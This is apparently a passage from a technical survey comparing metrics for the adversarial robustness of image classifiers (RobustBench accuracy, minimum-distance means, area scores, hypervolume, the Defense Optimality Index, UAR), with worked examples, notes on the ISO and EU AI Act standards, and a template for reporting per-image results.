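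Even when more attack steps no longer raise either curve, attacks alone can't prove that model A is less vulnerable than model B. The tester also needs a proven upper bound on A's inaccuracy that is below the lower bound on B's at every relevant perturbation size. For networks too large for a useful proof, the conclusion remains provisional, because a new attack might work much better on A.

If the curves cross at relevant perturbation sizes, the tester should report the range of sizes where they cross and which model is less vulnerable on each side. A range is better than a single point because the difference between the models near the crossing will usually be smaller than the margin of error. The choice of model then depends on the perturbation sizes that the user expects.

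Scionis and colleagues found a clear difference under ℓ∞ between a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and the one trained against all three norms. The all-norm network's curve was higher throughout, even though they gave the attack on it 4,000 passes per image and the attack on the ℓ∞ network 12,000. At 8/255, the all-norm network's inaccuracy was 64.0% and the ℓ∞ network's was 33.3%. But under AutoAttack at an ℓ1 size of 12, the all-norm network's inaccuracy was 58.7% and the ℓ∞ network's was 90.9%, so the result holds only for ℓ∞.

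## Single-number scores and benchmarks offered as a standard

A single score can rank two models even when their inaccuracy curves cross, because it fixes in advance how much each part of the curve counts. The most widely used score uses only one perturbation size. Most alternatives measure an area under the whole curve.

### Robust accuracy at one perturbation size

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, 1 − I₁(ε), at the usual ε for each data set and norm. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), people most often report the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255.

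Croce and colleagues accept a model into their ranking only if its gradients are generally nonzero, its output involves no randomness, and it doesn't run an optimisation each time it classifies an image. Models that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. The randomised "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence would not qualify. The team runs AutoAttack on each model instead of relying on the creators' results. If someone later finds a stronger attack on a model, the ranking uses the result of that attack.

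The tables that Croce and colleagues publish with their software show these leading entries, here converted to inaccuracies. The newest entries date from 2024.

| Data set and limit | Clean inaccuracy | Inaccuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 6.3% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 4.5% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 24.8% | 57.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 21.4% | 40.3% |

This protocol's main strength is that it makes results comparable. Under the same set of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a well-known robust network from 2018 has an inaccuracy of 56.0%, compared with 26.3% for the current leader. Testing at one perturbation size also takes far less computing than measuring a whole curve, and a model's creators can't make it look better by choosing a weak attack.

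AutoAttack alone can still rank models in the wrong order. The second-placed CIFAR-10 model has an inaccuracy of 24.7% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack adapted to one of its processing steps raised its inaccuracy to 26.9%. For another model, perturbations made on the network it was built from raised the inaccuracy from 28.7% to 35.8%. Extra attacks have changed the inaccuracy listed for 16 of the 99 entries on the RobustBench page, 11 of them by no more than 0.13 percentage points. AutoAttack is therefore accurate for most admitted models, but a few have needed large corrections.

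Small leads are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The top two ImageNet models are 0.12 points apart, or six images if the test used 5,000, as in the team's example command. That lead would exceed the margin of error for two models tested on the same images only if their results differed on fewer than ten of them.

The score also doesn't show how a model performs at other perturbation sizes. Croce and colleagues match each ranking to the kind of attack its models were trained to resist, so a model's creator knows the test's perturbation size in advance and can train for it. The rankings also cover only n = 1. Someone could run the same protocol for n = 5 by giving the attacks a top-5 loss, but couldn't calculate the result from the published top-1 figures.

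### The mean and median minimum distance

A score based on minimum distances needs no fixed ε. For image i with minimum distance dᵢ, robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε:

1 − I₁(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [dᵢ > ε]

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. As ε increases from zero, image i contributes 1 until ε reaches dᵢ and nothing afterwards, so its bracket has an area of exactly dᵢ. Adding up the images gives

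∫₀^∞ (1 − I₁(ε)) dε = (1/N) · Σᵢ dᵢ

The area under the robust-accuracy curve is therefore the mean minimum distance. The proof works for any n if dᵢ is the top-n distance.

In the ten-image example, the distances add up to 39 for top-1 and 74 for top-5, so the means are 3.9/255 and 7.4/255. The difference, 3.5/255, is the area between the two curves. It is also the average extra perturbation an attacker needs to push the true label out of the top five rather than just out of first place.

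The median is the perturbation size at which about half the images have become errors. In the example it is 2.5/255 for top-1 and 5.5/255 for top-5. How far the most robust images are from an error can change the mean a lot, but it doesn't affect the median. If the last image's top-1 distance rose from 12/255 to 42/255, the mean would rise from 3.9/255 to 6.9/255 and the median would stay the same. But the median is zero for any model that gets more than half of the clean images wrong, so it can't distinguish between two such models.

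If an attack finds no error on an image at any perturbation size, the image's measured distance is infinite, and so is the mean. Leaving the image out makes the model look more vulnerable than it is. For example, dropping the last of the ten images lowers the mean from 3.9/255 to 3.0/255. The median is finite as long as a little over half of the images have finite distances.

Attacks also bound the mean from above, and proofs bound it from below. In the earlier example, the imperfect attack found distances averaging 4.5/255, while the certified radii averaged 1.85/255. The true mean, 3.9/255, lies between them.

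Calculating the area from a few fixed perturbation sizes is less accurate than averaging the distances directly. Joining the ten-image results at 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12/255 with straight lines gives an area of 3.2/255 instead of the correct 3.9/255.

### Areas that allow for chance or clean accuracy

The mean distance gives an absurd result for the classifier that labels every picture a frog. It is infinite, because no perturbation can make the classifier mislabel the pictures that really show frogs. Several area-based scores adjust for chance or for clean accuracy.

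Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, subtract the accuracy of guessing. For C equally common classes, their accuracy-robustness area is

∫₀^S (1 − I₁(ε) − 1/C) dε

where S is the size at which robust accuracy has fallen to 1/C. The frog classifier scores zero. With 1,000 classes the subtraction is tiny, so on ImageNet the score will usually be close to the mean distance.

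They divide each ℓ2 size by the square root of the number of values in the image, so that results for different resolutions use the same scale. On CIFAR-10, one network classified 90.9% of clean images correctly and scored 0.0124. Another classified only 68.4% correctly but scored 0.0197, because its accuracy stayed above chance up to a perturbation size more than twice as large. The second network is more accurate only at sizes above about 0.013, which is an ℓ2 size of 0.72 before the division, so the first is still ahead at the ℓ2 size of 0.5 that RobustBench uses.

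Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, divide the area by clean accuracy. For sizes from 0 to E, their score is

R = (1/E) · ∫₀^E (1 − I₁(ε)) dε / (1 − I₁(0))

By the area identity, R is the average distance over the images the model initially gets right, with distances above E counted as E, divided by E. It therefore measures how much of its original accuracy a model keeps. A relative measure is reasonable for the original purpose, which was to compare networks for digits with networks for objects, since these started from about 99% and 80% accuracy respectively. But R is a poor guide to which model to use, because the frog classifier never loses any accuracy and so gets a perfect 1.

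*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) scores a classifier by the area under its accuracy curve, up to the perturbation size where accuracy drops below a minimum useful level. With a minimum of 70%, a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5 scored higher than networks trained against larger ones. Training against larger perturbations improved accuracy mainly where it was already below 70%, and reduced it at smaller perturbation sizes.

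A made-up comparison of two ten-class models shows how much these scores can conflict. The accurate model classifies 90% of clean images correctly, and each of those becomes an error at a perturbation size of 5/255. The weak but stable model classifies only 30% correctly, but those become errors only at 16/255. Distances and areas are in units of 1/255.

| Score | Accurate model | Weak but stable model |
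|---|---|---|
| Clean inaccuracy | 10% | 70% |
| Inaccuracy at 4/255 | 10% | 70% |
| Inaccuracy at 8/255 | 100% | 70% |
| Median distance | 5 | 0 |
| Mean distance | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Accuracy-robustness area | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Area divided by clean accuracy, up to 16/255 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Expected viable performance, minimum 50% | 4.5 | 0 |
| Expected viable performance, minimum 25% | 4.5 | 4.8 |

The weak model scores slightly better on the mean distance, and dividing by clean accuracy gives it a perfect score. Subtracting chance gives the accurate model the better score. Either model can score better on expected viable performance, depending on the minimum chosen. McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default minimum of 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for 1,000, but recommend basing the choice on the costs of a particular use.

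All three scores extend to larger n if top-n inaccuracy replaces top-1 inaccuracy. The chance level in the accuracy-robustness area then becomes n/C. If some labels can never leave the top n, the curve may level off above n/C, and the tester has to choose a largest perturbation size. Kunhardt and colleagues warn against using their score to compare tasks with different chance levels. The same warning applies to comparing scores for different values of n, since the chance level rises with n.

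### Adversarial hypervolume

Robust accuracy treats a barely correct answer and a confident one alike. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, proposed a score that also counts confidence. For each image, let F(z) be the lowest confidence in the true label that an attacker can force with a perturbation of size z. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under F from zero to a chosen limit, averaged over the images. In their main results, confidence is

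1 + log p_y / log C

or zero if that is negative, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true label. Certainty counts as 1, and a probability of 1/C or less counts as 0.

This score can change when the classifier's vulnerability doesn't. Suppose a classifier gives the true label a score of 2 and nine other labels a score of 0, so the true label's probability is 0.45 and the confidence is 0.65. Doubling all the label scores leaves the inaccuracy curve unchanged but raises the probability to 0.86 and the confidence to 0.93. An image can also add to the hypervolume after the classifier misclassifies it. If the true label has a probability of 0.45 and a rival has 0.50, the confidence is still 0.65.

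A second version uses the true label's probability minus the highest other probability, and gives no credit for wrong answers. It still depends on the scale of the scores. Neither version divides by clean accuracy, so a model with low clean accuracy isn't automatically rewarded for having less accuracy to lose, but it can benefit from being very confident about the images it classifies correctly.

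Both versions rank one pair of CIFAR-10 networks in the opposite order to RobustBench. RobustBench lists inaccuracies of 32.7% and 39.7% at 8/255, but the second network has the higher hypervolume, with 0.750 against 0.702 in the main version and 0.508 against 0.429 in the other. Guo and colleagues suggest that some robust networks are simply less confident. Their attack was weaker than RobustBench's on the first network, finding an inaccuracy of only 27.7%, so that network's hypervolume is probably too high and the true gap may be larger.

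For top-n, the second version can use the n-th highest rival instead of the highest. The main version uses only the true label's probability, so its score is the same for every n.

### The Defense Optimality Index

The newest of these scores compares each model with the best result that any model achieves on each image. Scionis and colleagues proposed it in July 2026. If dᵢ(f) is the distance an attack ensemble finds for model f on image i, the defence frontier is an imaginary model with the distance

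Dᵢ = max over all models g of dᵢ(g)

The Defense Optimality Index, or DOI, is the area under f's robust-accuracy curve divided by the area under the frontier's curve. Both areas run up to the size at which the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. No model has a distance beyond that point, so the area identity applies to both:

DOI(f) = Σᵢ dᵢ(f) / Σᵢ Dᵢ

The denominator is the same for every model, so DOI ranks models by their mean minimum distance, and the frontier only sets the scale. The ratio between two models' scores is the ratio between their mean distances. Adding a more robust model can increase the denominator and lower all the existing scores, but by the same factor, so their order can't change.

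DOI inherits the mean's sensitivity to a few very robust images. Suppose three models have these distances on three images, again in units of 1/255:

| Model | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean | DOI among A and B | DOI among all three | Mean, with distances capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 60% | 26% | 3.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4.0 | 80% | 34% | 2.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10.0 | – | 86% | 1.7 |

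Model C gets two of the three clean images wrong but has by far the highest DOI. Adding C cuts the scores of A and B by more than half without changing their order. Capping every distance at 5/255 reverses the order of all three models. It would be sensible to set the cap at the size where people stop recognising the pictures, but someone has to choose that size. Scionis and colleagues describe DOI as independent of ε, but it is more precise to say that it gives every perturbation size equal weight, including sizes at which the picture may no longer show its class.

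The next table gives the five highest ℓ∞ scores on each data set, with the inaccuracy under AutoAttack at the usual perturbation size. Each network is named after the first researcher on the team that trained it.

| Data set | Network | DOI | Inaccuracy at the customary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gowal | 87.7% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cui | 83.8% | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang | 83.7% | 32.2% |
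| CIFAR-10 | Pang | 81.7% | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Xu | 79.5% | 35.2% |
| ImageNet | Singh (first network) | 83.9% | 46.2% |
| ImageNet | Singh (second network) | 82.0% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet | Singh (third network) | 79.5% | 48.7% |
| ImageNet | Rodriguez-Munoz | 75.0% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet | Chen | 74.1% | 54.8% |

Fooling Gowal's network takes perturbations about 5% larger on average than fooling Cui's, although Gowal's makes slightly more errors at a perturbation size of 8/255. On ImageNet, the Rodriguez-Munoz network has the lowest inaccuracy at 4/255, by one image in 1,000, but ranks fourth by DOI.

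The order can change much more under ℓ2. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 attacks has the 14th-lowest inaccuracy of 20 at an ℓ2 size of 0.5, but the third-highest DOI. Someone who expects perturbations no larger than 0.5 would have little reason to prefer it.

The rankings barely depended on the amount of compute. For six of the eight combinations of data set and norm, the models ranked in the same order at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. But a model that masks its gradients could rank too high, and could also raise the frontier and lower every other model's score.

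DOI extends directly to top-n distances as long as they are all finite. If some labels can never leave the top n, the tester would again need a cap.

### Unforeseen Attack Robustness

The scores so far depend on a norm, but a real attacker might instead add fog to a picture or stretch it like rubber. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) introduced Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or UAR, for distortions that a model did not meet in training. For one type of distortion, it averages the model's accuracy over several sizes and divides by the performance of a network trained against that distortion:

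UAR = 100 × (model's average accuracy) / (average accuracy of the specially trained network)

If the model averages 30% accuracy and the specially trained network averages 60%, UAR is 50. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one whose creators knew which distortion to expect.

This division, unlike division by a model's own clean accuracy, doesn't give a weak model a high score just because its accuracy has little room to fall. A model that is right 10% of the time at every size still gets a low score if the specially trained network does much better. But the score depends on how good that network is and which sizes are averaged. OpenAI found that testing too narrow a range of sizes can reverse conclusions, and recommends testing up to the largest size at which people can still recognise the pictures. As with the other averages, a model can score high despite a steep drop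 in accuracy at one size.

UAR averages over perturbation sizes, so each type of distortion has its own score. Averaging those scores together would hide a model's worst weakness. *Auto-ART* cites a comparison of 16 models under nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved. A table of the UAR for each distortion, with the lowest marked, would show that weakness.

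To extend UAR to top-n, the tester would measure top-n accuracy for both the model and the specially trained network, and attack both with a loss designed for that n. Dividing the model's top-5 accuracy by the specially trained network's top-1 accuracy would overstate the model's robustness.

### Formal standards

None of these scores has become a legal or international standard. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour. Both parts describe how to carry out an assessment but let assessors choose the perturbation size, the value of n and the acceptable error rate.

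Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate, and requires providers to state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used. It does not prescribe a robustness metric or values for ε and n. The Act calls on the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and relies on supporting standards for technical detail. *Auto-ART* cites a study by Panfili and colleagues that found legal problems in turning the article's terms into standards.

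A provider could therefore report a low inaccuracy by choosing a very small ε or a large n, without departing from any metric the Act sets. Readers need the underlying measurements to judge that choice.

### A report from which others can compute any score

Testers don't have to agree on a score if they publish the distance for each image. Anyone can then calculate the score they prefer, including one that nobody has proposed yet. A complete report would contain:

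- **Model:** the exact weights and where to get them, the preprocessing and the input resolution.
- **Images:** an identifier and the true label for every image tested, including those the model gets wrong when they are clean, and how the tester chose them.
- **Perturbations:** the norm, the range of pixel values, any cap on a single pixel's change, and whether the tester rounded pixels to whole brightness steps.
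- **Clean results:** the true label's rank on each unperturbed image, which gives the clean inaccuracy for every n.
- **Distances:** for each image and each n, the smallest perturbation that caused an error and the attack that found it. If every attack failed, the report should give the largest size they searched.
- **Attacks:** the code version, loss, number of steps, restarts and random seeds for each attack.
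- **Cost:** the forward and backward passes spent on each image, including failed runs.
- **Proofs:** the certified radius for each image and n, where one exists.

Three of the ten example images might look like this in the results file, with distances in units of 1/255:

| Image | Clean rank of true label | Top-1 distance | Found by | Top-5 distance | Found by | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
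| 1 | 3 | 0 | No attack needed | 1 | Top-5 margin | 4,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | FMN | 3 | Top-5 margin | 8,000 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | APGD-min | 10 | Ordered attack | 8,000 |

The full ImageNet validation set would need 50,000 such rows, which would fit in a small file. Saving the perturbed images takes more space but lets others check each error without repeating the attack.

A reader can calculate these scores from the ten pairs of distances. The example assumes 1,000 classes, and distances and areas are in units of 1/255.

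| Score | Calculation | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy at 4/255 | Share of distances up to 4 | 70% | 40% |
| Median distance | Middle of the sorted distances | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Mean distance | Average of the distances | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Accuracy-robustness area | Area above the chance level, n/C | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| Area divided by clean accuracy, up to 12/255 | Cap distances at 12, average them, then divide by 12 and by clean accuracy | 0.36 | 0.53 |
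| Expected viable performance, minimum 50% | Area until accuracy falls below 50% | 2.1 | 4.5 |

DOI also requires the other models' distances on the same images, and UAR requires a separate file for each type of distortion, with results for the specially trained networks. The hypervolume can't be calculated from distances, so a tester who wants to support it also needs to save the lowest confidence that the attacks reached at each perturbation size.

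If the tester ran only fixed-budget attacks, the results show only that each image's distance, as measured by those attacks, lies between two sizes on the grid. The report should give both the largest size at which the attacks failed and the smallest at which one succeeded. For example, if they failed on an image at 4/255 and succeeded at 8/255, a reader can't tell whether they would succeed at 6/255. Computing the mean with 4/255 and then with 8/255 as the image's distance shows how much this uncertainty could change it.
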